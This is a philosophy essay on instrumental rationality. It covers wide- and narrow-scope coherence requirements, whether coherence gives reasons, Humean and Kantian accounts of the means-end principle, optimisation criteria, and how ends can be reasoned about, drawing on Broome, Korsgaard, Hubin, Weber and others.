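Philosophers mostly agree that an incoherent agent violates some requirement, but not about what it is. Consider a ruler who intends to stay in power, believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival, and does not intend to kill him. Let $E$ stand for his intending the end, $B$ for his believing that the intention to kill is necessary, and $M$ for his intending the means. If $R$ means "rationality requires that", there are two ways to write the requirement:

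$$\text{narrow: } (E \wedge B) \rightarrow R(M) \qquad\qquad \text{wide: } R\big((E \wedge B) \rightarrow M\big)$$

On the narrow reading, anyone who has the intention and the belief is required to intend the means. The ruler has both, so rationality requires him to intend the murder. If people also ought to do what rationality requires, he has given himself a duty to intend a murder merely by intending to keep power. Philosophers call this "bootstrapping".

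The wide reading, which became influential through Broome's *Normative requirements* (1999), applies the requirement to the whole conditional. The ruler must intend the murder, or give up the intention to stay in power, or give up the belief that the murder is necessary. It does not follow that he must intend the murder, because he could resign instead. Similarly, bachelors are necessarily unmarried and Tom is a bachelor, but it does not follow that Tom is necessarily unmarried, because he could get married.

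The wide reading has problems too. The most intuitive is that it treats the three ways out alike. A ruler who keeps his end but stops believing, without new evidence, that the murder is necessary has become coherent, but this looks more like wishful thinking than good sense. Defenders answer that he violates a separate requirement about which attitudes one may base on which others.

The wide reading also faces a problem when people cannot give up their ends. Suppose the ruler is psychologically unable to change either his intention or his belief. He can then become coherent only by intending the murder. If he ought to be coherent, and ought to take the necessary means to whatever he ought to do, then he ought to intend the murder. So the wide reading avoids this conclusion only if he can change his intention or belief, or if the principle about necessary means is false.

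Raz thinks that the wide reading leads to bootstrapping even when the ruler can change his mind. He argues that if the ruler has a reason to do one of several things, the ruler has a reason to do each of them, since each would satisfy the original reason. The ruler would therefore have a reason to intend the murder, though perhaps a heavily outweighed one. Broome devised the example of the lunch to answer this argument. You have a reason either to eat your lunch or to kill yourself, because either would prevent hunger, but it does not follow that you have a reason to kill yourself. That seems a good reply to Raz, but it does not help with the ruler who cannot change his mind. Way argues in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason* that three serious objections to the wide reading all depend on one assumption about the reasons behind the requirement, and he defends a version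 without it.

### Whether coherence gives anyone a reason

Even if the wide reading is right, the ruler could ask why he should care about being coherent. Broome compares rationality with other sources of requirements, such as convention, which requires people to shake hands with the right hand. Offering the left is incorrect by that standard, but that doesn't settle whether anyone has a reason to follow it. In earlier work, Broome wrote as though rationality gives reasons. By 2005 he had become agnostic and thought he was "simply being careless" when he wrote that way. In *Is rationality normative?* (2007) he examined the arguments that rationality gives reasons and found none satisfactory.

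Raz holds that incoherence shows that a capacity is malfunctioning. We have reason to be rational agents because of the good this lets us achieve, but it does not follow that we have reason to be coherent on each occasion. If someone cannot shake off an intention to kill his boss, it is no loss if his ability to pursue it fails. Wallace, in *Comment on Raz*, accepts that taking the means to our ends is part of functioning well, but thinks this does not fully explain the principle's significance. When we tell the car buyer that she is being irrational, we seem to be asking her to change her mind, not merely reporting a fault.

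Kolodny (2005), in *Why be rational?*, denies that there are reasons to comply with rational requirements in general. He attributes the pressure we feel to comply to our own beliefs about what we have reason to do, which may be false. This explanation fits many cases, but not that of someone who knows she ought to abandon her plan to kill her boss and instead forms the intention to poison the office coffee, which she believes is the only way to carry it out. She acts against her own view of her reasons but becomes more coherent in one respect, and Kolodny's account has trouble explaining how.

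*The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* raises a more radical doubt. Sylvan accepts there that attitudes should fit together but denies that any of this fit is instrumental. When someone builds a toy house for fun, laying a block is part of building it, as playing a measure is part of playing a sonata, and Sylvan does not count parts or preconditions as means. Sylvan thinks that people who do treat their own actions as mere means, such as factory workers who see no value in their work beyond the wage, are alienated from what they do, and that full rationality could not require such alienation.

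The point about parts is largely about the word "means", which most of this literature uses in the wider sense given earlier. Someone who intends to build the house but won't intend to lay any blocks is incoherent, whether or not we call laying them a means. The argument from alienation is less convincing for ordinary cases. A person who takes a painkiller only to get rid of a headache seems fully rational. Sylvan could reply that the means here is the pill, not the act of taking it, and that using a pill for its proper purpose needs no special instrumental principle.

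Several philosophers have tried to say what reason there is to be coherent. Kant and Korsgaard look for the answer in what it is to will an end. Michael Bratman argues that coherence is part of governing oneself, which we have reason to do for its own sake. This would also deal with the ruler who cannot change his end, because he is not governing himself in that matter and so the reason lapses. John Brunero objects that people may not know they are unable to give up an end, and may still deliberate carefully, decide to take the means, and seem to govern themselves well.

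Jonathan Way appeals instead to wasted attention. Keeping an intention requires one to monitor progress and stay ready to act, and that attention is wasted if one will not take a necessary step. The waste is real but often small, and other considerations could outweigh it. It would be odd if the car buyer stopped being irrational whenever keeping her idle intention brought her some pleasure. Alex Worsnip proposes that incoherence gives us a reason to treat certain combinations as off-limits when we deliberate. The ruler may consider killing his rival and staying in power, or sparing him and giving up power. He should not treat "stay in power, believe that this takes an intention to kill, and don't form it" as an option. Worsnip thinks it is simply fitting to deliberate in this way, but someone who doubted that coherence matters might doubt this as well.

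Brunero thinks we can explain what is wrong with incoherence without finding a reason against it. On his view, a belief is supposed to be true and an intention is supposed to control action, much as a liver is supposed to filter blood. The car buyer believes she will get the car only if she intends to make an offer, but she does not intend to make one. Either this belief is false or her intention to buy the car will fail. Brunero also argues that incoherence can be beneficial. He imagines Professor Henri Liable, who plans to get his new course certified and knows that this means contacting some administrators, but does not intend to contact them. His head of department, who can tell what people intend, likes him for having the plan and gives him less work because he never follows through. Henri therefore seems to have a good reason to remain incoherent.

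In *Brunero's Non-Normative Disjunctivism and Means-Ends Reasoning* (*Organon F*), Lee (2025) replies that calling someone irrational is a criticism, and that Henri can't answer it by pointing to the benefits. "I shall visit Venice; buying a ticket is necessary; so I shall buy a ticket" is valid practical reasoning, because the first intention cannot succeed unless the last one does. Lee concludes that every rational agent has a reason to be coherent, because incoherent agents are open to justified criticism.

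This is probably not enough to refute Brunero. He already accepts that the intention to visit Venice will fail without the ticket, and the dispute is over whether that failure gives the traveller a reason. Lee also concedes a lot in discussing a smoker who can't give up his intention to smoke, believes he must buy cigarettes to do so, and does not intend to buy any. Lee allows that if smoking threatens the man's life, it might be more reasonable for him to stay incoherent, though he would still be violating a rational requirement. That is compatible with there always being some reason to be coherent, but it is hard to reconcile with Lee's stronger claim that one always ought to be. Kiesewetter and Worsnip conclude that every position in this debate still faces deep challenges.

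### Why the end does not justify the means

Whether or not the car buyer has a reason to be coherent, her end does not by itself justify making an offer. Broome notes that he, Raz, Bratman and Wallace agree that one cannot create a reason to pursue an end just by adopting it. White's example is a person who decides to rotate the square tiles on a bathroom floor by 90 degrees, which will make no difference to how the floor looks or works. The person will have to tear up the tiles, turn them and stick them down again. If the decision gave the person a reason to take each of these steps, it would also give them a reason to do the whole pointless job, since the job consists of those steps.

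One could insist that the decision does create a very weak reason. White answers that reasons are supposed to guide the choice of an end. A person deciding whether to rotate the tiles needs to know whether there is enough reason to tear them up, and the answer cannot depend on having already decided to do it.

The same goes for an organisation with a target. Suppose the hospital's managers intend to achieve the lowest average wait available, and believe they can do so only by intending to adopt the short-stays-only schedule. If they keep the target but do not intend to adopt the schedule, they are incoherent. They can resolve this by adopting the schedule or dropping the target, and coherence alone does not favour either.

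There may be a limited exception when someone chooses between equally good options. A shopper choosing between two equally good cans of beans has no more reason to take the left one than the right. Some philosophers suggest that once she intends to take the left one, the intention gives her more reason to take it. Even if they are right, this is only because either can was already an acceptable choice, so the exception does not apply to the ruler or the madman.

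### Decision theory and actions that take time

This literature is mostly about intentions, which an agent either has or lacks, whereas decision theory works with preferences, which come in degrees. Way explains why the difference matters in an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone may want to finish a paper tonight and also want to see a film on its last showing. Wanting both is not irrational, even though at least one desire will go unsatisfied, but intending both would be. Decision theory covers how to weigh the two desires, while the requirement of coherence applies once the person has settled on one.

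Grading outcomes helps when the means are uncertain. Suppose a finished review is worth 10, a review promised but never written is worth −5 because it delays the journal, and declining is worth 0. If Procrastinate has a one in ten chance of finishing, accepting has an expected utility of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.5, so Procrastinate should decline. If Dispatch has a nine in ten chance, accepting has an expected utility of 8.5, so Dispatch should accept. The calculation treats Procrastinate's future laziness as a fact to predict, like the weather. A critic could object that Procrastinate ought to accept and then write the review.

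Sergio Tenenbaum thinks decision theory has the wrong starting point. In *Rational Powers in Action II*, a post about his book of that name, he contrasts it with an older, "classical" kind of theory, which he finds in Kant. Classical theories connect one extended action to another, as when someone makes batter to make a cake. Decision theory connects mental states at a moment, such as preferences, to a choice at that moment, so it doesn't assess the action that follows. If Mary prefers an apple to a pear and chooses the apple, she has chosen well by that standard. But if she fetches it by climbing an electric fence and predictably loses her sense of taste, she has not acted rationally. A decision theorist can reply by listing "apple, by way of the fence" as a separate option. Tenenbaum thinks that however finely we describe the options, some further circumstance would reverse the agent's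 preference.

Tenenbaum also describes daydreaming on the subway on his way to work. At any moment he could have marked a paper, read a book or moved to a slightly better seat. If any of these had a higher utility, then he fell short of decision theory's standard of ideal rationality. Yet he was riding the subway to get to work, and he did that without fault. The usual response is that people with limited minds should rely on rules of thumb rather than always try to maximise utility. Tenenbaum replies that this still leaves an ideal that nobody could live up to for long, whereas his journey seems to have been perfectly rational.

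Projects that take years raise a further difficulty. Tenenbaum holds that whether someone rationally pursued the end of writing a book between 2010 and 2020 depends on the whole period, and that judging each moment separately would not settle it. A writer might have a good enough reason for each day off and still end up, unreasonably, with no book.

Tenenbaum's objection to complete rankings bears most directly on optimisation. He wants to read novels and to do his job properly, but he has no view on whether a life with 3,182 novels and barely adequate work is better than one with 3,181 novels and slightly better work. Standard decision theory requires him to prefer one of these lives or be indifferent between them. Some versions allow gaps in the ranking, but he thinks they still start from the wrong attitudes. He argues that a theory of instrumental rationality should not prescribe what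 agents care about, only that they pursue it efficiently and coherently. Such a theory should give no grounds for objecting to the madman's end.

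## Whether instrumental reason can stand without norms for ends

If instrumental rationality concerns only how people pursue their ends, the madman can be at fault for not pressing the button, but not for his end. Instrumentalists accept this. Their critics think nobody can be required to take the means to an end unless there are also norms about which ends to have. The dispute bears on whether a success criterion can justify itself, because an optimiser's criterion serves as an end.

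### Hume on reason and passion

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume claims that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger, to accept total ruin in order to spare a stranger the slightest discomfort, or to knowingly prefer a lesser good to a greater one.

Hume thinks reason cannot correct these preferences, though he does not recommend them. Reason discovers truth and falsehood, and he thinks a passion such as fear or desire cannot be false because it does not represent the world as being any particular way. Mason (2005), in *Hume and Humeans on Practical Reason*, explains that Hume was arguing against rationalists such as William Wollaston, who treated actions as a kind of assertion and thought that wrong actions assert falsehoods. Hume does allow that people may call a passion unreasonable in two cases. It may rest on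 a belief in something that does not exist, as when someone hears the cat and fears a burglar. Or a person may misjudge causes and effects and choose means that will not achieve the end. Even then, Hume thinks the fault lies in the judgement, and someone who would sacrifice the world to spare a finger may have made no such mistake.

Hume concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". Mason lists several philosophers, including Korsgaard, Jean Hampton, John McDowell and Broome, who read Hume as denying that practical reason exists, although the line sounds like a theory on which practical reason finds means. On their reading, if a thirsty person learns that there is a tap in the next room and goes there, reason supplied only a fact about the tap. Korsgaard adds that Hume recognises only causal necessity. He can therefore say that the belief about the tap will cause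 the person to go, but not that reason requires it.

Whether the reading is fair depends on what "practical reason" means. If it means any capacity to direct one's plans well or badly, Hume would have to deny that people have this capacity, a radical view. But he may have denied only that directing one's plans is a kind of reasoning.

### Claims that go by Hume's name

Whatever Hume himself thought, philosophers now use "Humean" for several claims, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates:

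- **All reasons are instrumental.** A reason to do something is always that it will help to bring about some state of affairs that is wanted or valuable.
- **All deliberation is about means.** Once people know what they want, they have nothing further to work out about which ultimate ends to pursue.
- **Instrumental coherence is the only kind of coherence that action requires.**

The claim about coherence is hard to defend. A woman who believes she ought to phone her mother but refuses to intend to is incoherent, and so is one who intends to spend all of Saturday in Leeds and all of the same Saturday in York, but neither has to be refusing a means. Someone who thinks that all reasons serve the agent's desires will accept both of the other claims, but a person can accept one without the other. Someone who thinks that every reason is a reason to bring about something valuable, whether or not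 anybody wants it, accepts that all reasons are instrumental but may still deliberate at length about which things are valuable.

If the only truth about reasons were that they pass from ends to means, there would be no reasons at all, because there would be nothing to pass on. *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (Hubin 2001) therefore divides the modern Humean theory into two claims. The first is that reasons pass from ends to means, which almost everybody accepts. The second is that an agent's reasons start from the agent's own desires or values, and this is not a claim about means.

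Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, points out that the instruction to take the means to one's ends does not tell anyone to seek the greatest total satisfaction of their desires, or to sacrifice a particular desire to that total. Such a sacrifice needs a defence, much as sacrificing one person's happiness to the general happiness of a society would. Korsgaard concludes that maximum satisfaction is a substantive view of what is good for a person. A decision theorist can answer that utility only represents a consistent ranking and is not a further thing to want. That seems right, but the theory then assumes that the agent has already settled how to rank the conflicting desires.

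### Korsgaard's argument

Immanuel Kant called the requirement to take the means to one's ends a hypothetical imperative. It applies to people because they will a particular end. "You ought to exercise", for example, applies to someone who wills to be healthy. A categorical imperative applies whatever ends one has. Kant thought hypothetical imperatives needed little explanation, because willing an end includes willing the indispensable means within one's power. Willing an end means setting out to bring it about, rather than only wishing for it.

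Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, thinks that it does need explaining, and argues that the principle of taking the means "cannot stand alone". Her argument against Humeans runs roughly as follows:

1. A principle is a norm for an agent only if the agent could violate it.
2. If an agent's end is just whatever the agent in fact pursues, then anything the agent does counts as taking the means to that end.
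3. On this account of ends, nobody can violate the principle of taking the means, so it is not a norm.
4. For it to be a norm, an agent's end must be something the agent might fail to pursue, such as what the agent has reason to want or "really" wants.
5. In that case, it must be true that the agent ought to pursue this end, even when about to pursue something else.
6. That is a norm for ends. So there is no requirement to take the means unless there are also norms for ends.

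### Whether anyone can violate the principle

Hubin illustrates the thought behind the first premise with the king in Antoine de Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, who claims that even the sun obeys him. When the prince asks for a sunset, the king consults an almanac and promises to command one for about twenty to eight. Nobody disobeys him, because he commands only what is going to happen anyway. A theory of rationality would be empty if it likewise required people to do only what they were going to do anyway.

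The premise as stated is too strong, though. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, volunteers were told to give another person electric shocks, not knowing that the shocks were fake. A volunteer who refuses because one must not harm innocent people is following that norm, even though giving the shocks would have harmed nobody. Hubin thinks the king's real fault is that he fits his commands to people's conduct, when people should fit their conduct to norms. Korsgaard could probably accept this amendment.

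The second premise describes revealed preference, a view some economists have held, which says that people's preferences are simply what they choose or are disposed to choose. Amartya Sen objected that, with preference defined in this way, people can hardly avoid maximising their own utility unless they are inconsistent. Hubin argues that they cannot avoid it at all, so everybody is always an optimiser. The standard example of inconsistency is someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, pays a dollar for each swap, and ends up with the original item and three dollars less. But Hubin's Arnold pays a dollar to sit in a jacuzzi, a dollar for the sauna, a dollar for the pool and a dollar to return to the jacuzzi, and nobody thinks him irrational, because he wanted a while in each. The person making the swaps might also have wanted each item for a while, and we cannot tell from behaviour alone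 whether they did.

Hubin's solution is to define an agent's ends by what she values for its own sake rather than by her conduct. In his example, Amelia wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother. She keeps the peace because she believes this will help, but only standing up for herself would, so her ends give her a reason to act differently.

This shows that a Humean theory can recommend a change, but it does not yet show that Amelia is irrational. Korsgaard distinguishes violating a principle from making a mistake. Someone who puts olives in a glass of vinegar, thinking it is vodka, has made a factual error but is acting sensibly given what they believe. If every failure to take the means to one's ends were like this, the instrumental principle would only describe how people respond to information. Telling someone to see a dentist would amount to predicting that they would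 go if they understood what was at stake.

Hubin has a better example, though he uses it for another purpose. Amelia learns that her efforts are hopeless but keeps making them and neglects her other ends. She and the car buyer who refuses to make an offer both seem to fail by their own standards. A theory that identifies ends with values or intentions can therefore meet Korsgaard's demand that people be able to violate the principle.

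### Ends pursued against one's own judgement

Korsgaard then argues that an end which people can fail to pursue must have some standing that merely wanting it does not give it. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, agrees, since a person can want something very much and do nothing to get it without being irrational. But he denies that the agent must approve of the end.

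In one of Wallace's examples, a man in a spiteful mood resolves to burn all his roommate's books, without believing it is in any way good or justified. He can still fail, for instance by forgetting the cookbooks in the kitchen. In another, someone decides at midnight to buy a bottle of rum, against his better judgement, and tracks down the one shop that sells it. Wallace calls this skill "cleverness". If the drinker were determined to have the rum but would not take the one step needed to get it, he would be irrational in another way besides having chosen badly.

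Korsgaard anticipates someone like the book burner in her "heroic existentialist", who chooses an end without thinking it good. She argues that he must at least regard his own choice as giving him a reason, since otherwise he would have nothing to say to himself when tempted to stop. Wallace answers that the book burner can tell himself that he has resolved to do this. That doesn't justify what he does, but people can carry on without a justification. Wallace concedes that such intentions are a poor basis for long-term plans. It would be odd for someone to say he intends to stay at home next Saturday while believing he ought to go to work, because he would then be hoping not to carry out his intention.

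These cases seem to break the link between the fourth and fifth premises. A person can fail to carry out an intention, and can have one without believing that they ought to pursue the end. Wallace gives the resulting requirement the wide reading. It therefore gives the book burner no reason to fetch the cookbooks, since he could also become coherent by giving up his plan to burn books. Korsgaard can still say that such a requirement is too thin to settle what the book burner ought to do, and Wallace would agree.

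### Where reasons start

Hubin makes a different reply to the fifth premise. When Korsgaard says that Humeans need a norm telling people to pursue what they "really" want, he thinks she is only repeating the Humean theory, so Humeans cannot be going beyond it by accepting this. He suggests that her underlying worry is about where reasons come from, and puts it as three claims that cannot all be true if practical reason supports anything:

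- Whatever practical reason supports, it supports because it serves the agent's ends.
- Ends cannot pass on reasons unless there are reasons for the ends.
- There are no reasons for or against ultimate ends in themselves.

Most critics reject the third claim. Hubin rejects the second, using an analogy with law. A statute is valid because a more basic law authorised it, and a constitution may in turn authorise that law. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that this chain ends in a basic rule that officials simply accept, which is neither valid nor invalid because it sets the test of validity. He compared asking whether the rule is valid to asking whether the standard metre bar in Paris is a metre long. Hubin thinks that an agent's ultimate values play the same role. On his view, they are brute facts about the agent, and an act is "rationally advisable" when it stands in the right relation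 to them.

Warren Quinn (1993) doubted that brute facts of this kind could give someone a reason to act. He imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off, though he does not want to hear music or news. Quinn could not see how this disposition gave the man "even a prima facie reason to turn on radios". If it gives him none, then being disposed to bring something about is not enough to make doing so rational.

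Hubin accepts this but denies that it touches his theory. People are disposed to fall asleep in department meetings, and nobody concludes that they value doing so. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, gives a fuller account of ends. Roughly, a state of affairs is dear to someone if it would please her to think of it fully and vividly. A plumber concentrating on a dripping tap still cares about his children, because the thought of their happiness would please him if he had it. Fehige says that whether instrumentalism is plausible depends on how much one builds into the notion of an end.

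Suppose the radio man would be delighted to think of every radio playing. Many people would say he has a small reason to turn one on. Someone on Quinn's side could reply that the reason comes from the value of the delight, not from his caring about radios. Hubin suspects that no addition to the description would have satisfied Quinn.

Argument probably can't take either side further, since Hubin gives up much of what Korsgaard wants from the word "ought". His "advisable" means only that an act serves the agent's own values, and he says that he would urge people with Nazi values to act against the reasons they have in this sense. An instrumentalist like Hubin is therefore consistent, but does not claim that ends justify themselves. The same would apply to a success criterion such as the hospital's average wait, which sets the test for which schedule is best but cannot itself be judged by that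 test.

### Whether the instrumental norm is as strange as a moral one

Many people doubt that there are moral norms because they find it hard to see how a norm could bind someone regardless of what that person wants. Such authority seems to have no place in a scientific account of the world. In *The Authority of Reason* (1998), Hampton replied that the instrumental norm, "Take the means to your ends", has this kind of authority because it applies even to people who do not want to be efficient. Finlay (2009), in *Against all reason?*, attributes the general argument to Thomas Nagel and Korsgaard as well. People are supposed to recognise the norm whatever they desire, so it cannot depend on any particular desire. Anyone who accepts one norm of this kind seems to have no principled ground for ruling out others.

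Even if the argument works, it only removes one objection to moral norms and does not show that there are any. Finlay thinks it does not work, because there is no instrumental norm of reason. *Against All Reason?* sets two tests for a candidate norm. It must be reasonable to expect people to comply with it, and it must be possible for them to violate it. Finlay holds that some versions of the instrumental norm pass one test and some pass the other, but none passes both.

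Some versions of the norm fail. A norm requiring people to take the means to everything they want is easy to violate, but it would be unreasonable to expect anyone to comply, since most people want far more than they can pursue. If someone's end is whatever they are actually doing, the norm is impossible to violate. Wallace's version looks more promising. It seems reasonable to expect the car buyer either to make an offer or to stop intending to buy the car, and she does neither. To exclude this case, one would have to show that she does not really intend to buy it. That may be true of some people who never get round to things, but it is hard to believe of all of them.

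Finlay proposes instead that each desire for an end creates its own requirement to pursue the means. This avoids a general norm independent of desire, and so avoids Hampton's comparison. It also seems to imply that the madman is required to press the button.

### Korsgaard's later version

Kant thought that the categorical imperative needed a special defence because it was unclear how reason alone could move anyone to act. He saw no such difficulty about hypothetical imperatives, apparently because the desire for the end supplies the motive. Korsgaard (2024) argues in *How We Can Be Free* that this was a mistake.

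A desire to be healthy may prompt someone to think about exercising, but on her account the reason to exercise comes from willing to be healthy. A duty to stay healthy could give the same reason to someone who had no desire for health. She also distinguishes particular hypothetical imperatives, such as "You ought to exercise", from the general principle of taking the means to the ends one wills, which is not hypothetical because it applies unconditionally to every rational being. Thomas Hill had argued that the principle is hypothetical, because it yields no specific instructions until one knows a person's ends. The disagreement is partly about the label, since Hill accepts that any fully rational person would follow the principle, whatever that person desires.

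Korsgaard holds that both the instrumental and the moral principle come from the nature of action, and that to act is to be the cause of something oneself. To cause anything, an agent has to be effective, which involves taking the means. For the effects to be the agent's own doing, the agent must also act on a principle he or she has chosen. The 1997 argument went from the instrumental principle to norms for ends, but here both principles have the same source, and neither is more mysterious than the other.

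If willing an end includes willing the means, nobody can will the end and refuse the means, so the principle again becomes impossible to violate. Korsgaard replies that the principle sets the standard for willing, and that some attempts at willing fail to meet it. The car buyer's attempt would then be defective.

Korsgaard has more trouble accounting for Wallace's book burner. She holds that the instrumental principle requires action only when both the end and the means are morally permissible, so it requires nothing of him. Yet if he is determined to burn every book and refuses to fetch the ones in the kitchen, he still seems to fall short in some way. She also acknowledges a gap in the case for morality. Kant still had to show that agents must choose principles they would regard as laws for anyone in the same circumstances. Without that step, a person could act effectively on a principle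 of his own and still treat others badly. Other defenders of Kant take a different view, and *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* presents his theory as one in which instrumental reason needs no such support.

Someone might also ask why they should care about the standards of action at all. Korsgaard answers with a thought experiment in which you know that a device in your brain will determine everything you think today. You decide to work, then realise that the device made you decide this. You rebel and go shopping, then realise that the device caused that too. Trying to outguess it doesn't help you decide what to do, so you have to choose as if you were free. She infers that people must also regard the principles of practical reason as binding on them. But even if nobody can avoid choosing, she may need a further argument to show that the standards she finds in choice deserve respect.

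### Lewis Carroll's regress

Another argument about the instrumental principle starts from a puzzle in logic that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. A Tortoise accepts two premises:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

It follows that (Z) the two sides are equal to each other, but the Tortoise asks why he has to accept this. Achilles adds a premise, (C), that if A and B are true then Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still asks why he has to accept Z. Achilles can go on adding premises for ever. The Tortoise will not draw a conclusion from premises he accepts, and another premise does not change this.

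The practical version concerns someone who is instrumentally incoherent. Suppose a friend persuades the car buyer to adopt the further end of being instrumentally rational. She recognises that this end requires her either to intend to make an offer or to give up on the car. But she does not act on what her ends require, so she does not act on this one either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Peter Railton uses the regress against a sceptic who asks, "Why should I comply with the norms of practical rationality?" Railton thinks the sceptic is asking whether complying would serve his ends, and so already relies on instrumental rationality. The regress also prevents the sceptic from treating this reliance as one more end that he could drop at will. But the sceptic may regard instrumental rationality as a capacity rather than an end. He can then admit that he has and uses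 this capacity, and still ask for a reason to use it.

James Dreier concludes that instrumental rationality has a special status because a person without it could not have reasons at all. If someone does not care about morality, we can at least imagine giving her a desire to be moral, which she would then take steps to satisfy. But a desire to be instrumentally rational would do nothing for someone who never takes steps to satisfy her desires. Humeans can therefore answer Hampton by accepting this one norm that does not depend on desire, with a principled reason for accepting no others. This answer assumes that reasons have to engage a person through her desires, which Korsgaard and Hampton would dispute.

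The regress fits Korsgaard's argument against a different opponent, the rationalist who treats the instrumental principle as a truth that people perceive and then apply. She objects that this view cannot explain how the principle moves anyone to act. A person who merely accepted it as true would be in the Tortoise's position. She calls the general principles of practical reason, moral and instrumental, part of its "logic", meaning that people use them to work out what to do. Korsgaard therefore thinks that willing anything at all involves instrumental rationality, but not only that.

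### A rule that is not part of the objective

The same point applies to optimisation. Someone who chooses by a score needs the score and also a rule for getting from the score to a choice, such as "pick the highest". Suppose one tries to put the rule into the objective by adding a bonus $b > 0$ for following it:

$$f'(x) = f(x) + b \cdot [x \text{ scores highest on } f]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. Each of the hospital's three schedules is scored as the negative of its average wait, so "long stays first" gets −13, "short stays first" gets −5 and "short stays only" gets −3.5. A bonus of 10 raises "short stays only" to 6.5, but it already had the highest score. A planner who picks the highest score therefore makes the same choice with or without the bonus, and one who draws lots ignores it.

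Making the bonus depend on the new total does not help. Suppose a schedule gets 10 extra points if it has the highest score once the bonus has been added. If long stays first gets the bonus, its score is −3, which beats −5 and −3.5, so it qualifies. But either of the other schedules would also come top if it got the bonus. Any of the three can therefore qualify, and the criterion no longer determines which to choose. Rewarding an option for satisfying the criterion does not help to show that the criterion is a good one.

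So the step from score to choice cannot consist only of one more item in the score. This does not show that the step involves a norm, let alone a moral one. A spreadsheet that sorts the schedules by average wait also performs a step that appears in none of its columns, and in people the step may be a habit or a capacity. Even if it is a norm, as Dreier and Korsgaard think, it does not favour one measure over another. The planner who counts only the eight treated patients follows the rule "pick the highest" as closely as the planner who counts all ten. Criticising the first planner requires a reason to care about the two people left out, and the rule does not provide one.

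## How ends can be justified

Many people have doubted that anyone can reason about whether an aim such as the shortest average wait is worth having, as opposed to how to achieve it.

### Weber's doubt

The sociologist Max Weber thought that rational action includes more than finding means. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, he distinguishes two kinds of rational action from action out of emotion or habit. Instrumentally rational agents use their expectations about things and people to attain chosen ends, and they weigh the means, the side effects and the relative importance of different ends. Value-rational agents believe that some form of behaviour has absolute value, and engage in it for its own sake whether or not it is likely to succeed. Weber's examples include people who do what they think duty, honour or a religious call requires, whatever happens to them as a result.

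Most actions mix the two kinds of rationality. The planner is value-rational in keeping all ten patients because he believes the hospital owes them treatment, and instrumentally rational in then looking for the shortest average wait. Weber adds that absolute values always look irrational from the instrumental point of view, because the more unconditionally people serve a value, the less the consequences influence them. He meant these categories to help explain what people do, so calling the planner value-rational describes his belief without endorsing it.

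In his lecture *Science as a Vocation*, Weber considers whether anyone could establish such a belief and asks what science can offer people who want to know how to live. Science can show them which means an end requires and what side effects to expect. If they find the means unacceptable, it can show them that they must choose between the end and the means. Philosophical analysis can also show which ultimate outlook a practical stand follows from and which outlooks the stand contradicts.

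Weber thinks that science can no longer help when the question is which ultimate values to hold. Medicine presupposes that doctors should preserve life and reduce suffering, but no medical finding shows that they should keep alive a dying patient who begs to die. Nor can science refute the Sermon on the Mount's teaching about turning the other cheek, or the opposing view that people who do not resist evil share responsibility for it. He holds that ultimate values are in irreconcilable conflict and that each person has to decide between them.

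Weber leaves more room for reasoning about ends than this suggests. If someone learns that her aim requires means she finds repugnant, or that two of her convictions rest on incompatible outlooks, that is relevant to what she should aim at. Weber's conclusion also depends on what counts as "science". No experiment could settle whether to turn the other cheek, but there might still be better reasons on one side. Weber is right that such conflicts are deep and lasting, but long disagreement doesn't show that a question has no answer.

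### Horkheimer's charge

Max Horkheimer, who helped to found the Frankfurt School of social theory, saw Weber's pessimism as part of a wider decline. *Eclipse of Reason* (Horkheimer, 1947) contrasts two conceptions of reason. "Subjective reason" is the ability to calculate probabilities and fit means to ends that people take for granted. "Objective reason" is an order in the world itself, including nature and society, and a life is reasonable to the degree that it harmonises with this order. Horkheimer finds the second conception in Plato, Aristotle, the scholastics and the German idealists, who regarded reasoning about means as a limited part of reason. He argues that over several centuries people came to treat this part as the whole. On the resulting view, one can compare two aims rationally only as means to a third.

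He thinks the political consequences are serious. Many people support human rights because rights protect their interests. If a powerful group decides that a dictatorship would suit it better and has a real chance of setting one up, the only objection within subjective reason is the risk to the group itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Max Horkheimer*, he and Theodor Adorno extended the criticism to the sciences, where they saw a drive to make nature calculable in order to make it useful.

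However, an unwelcome consequence does not refute a view, and few philosophers today would defend democracy by appealing to a rational order of all beings. A more direct answer to the instrumentalist would be to show how people can reason about an end without treating it as a means to something else. Philosophers have proposed several ways of doing this since the 1960s.

### Making a vague end precise

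Aurel Kolnai argued in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962) that Aristotle was wrong to say we deliberate only about means. The hard part is usually deciding which of several competing ends to pursue, and how much each should count. Even choosing a means can raise this problem, since it may damage something else people care about.

Wiggins developed a related idea from his distinction between the causes and the constituents of an end. People often have a vague idea of what they want, such as a satisfying profession or an interesting holiday. Before they can look for the means to an interesting holiday, they have to work out what kind of holiday would be both interesting to them and practicable. Wiggins calls this a search for the best specification of the end. Seeing what is available may then change their idea of what they want.

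*Specifying ends* (Richardson, 1994) presents specification as an alternative both to deducing what to do from a rule and to reasoning from end to means. Roughly, one end specifies another if anyone who achieves the first thereby achieves the second, and if the first adds relevant detail about what to do, when, where, how or for whom. For example, "eat dinner with my children on weekdays" specifies "spend more time with my children". A parent could not deduce the first end from the second, because weekend walks would also achieve the second. Eating together does not cause the parent to spend time with the children, because it is already a way of doing so.

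Richardson says that this is possible because the ends people start with are not strictly universal in form. For example, someone who wants to be honest has not yet decided whether keeping quiet about a surprise party is an exception. In the dissertation *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Richardson says that people should avoid deciding arbitrarily by choosing the specification that best fits all their other ends. The chapter *Ultimate ends* uses examples to extend this kind of deliberation to ends that people value only for their own sake.

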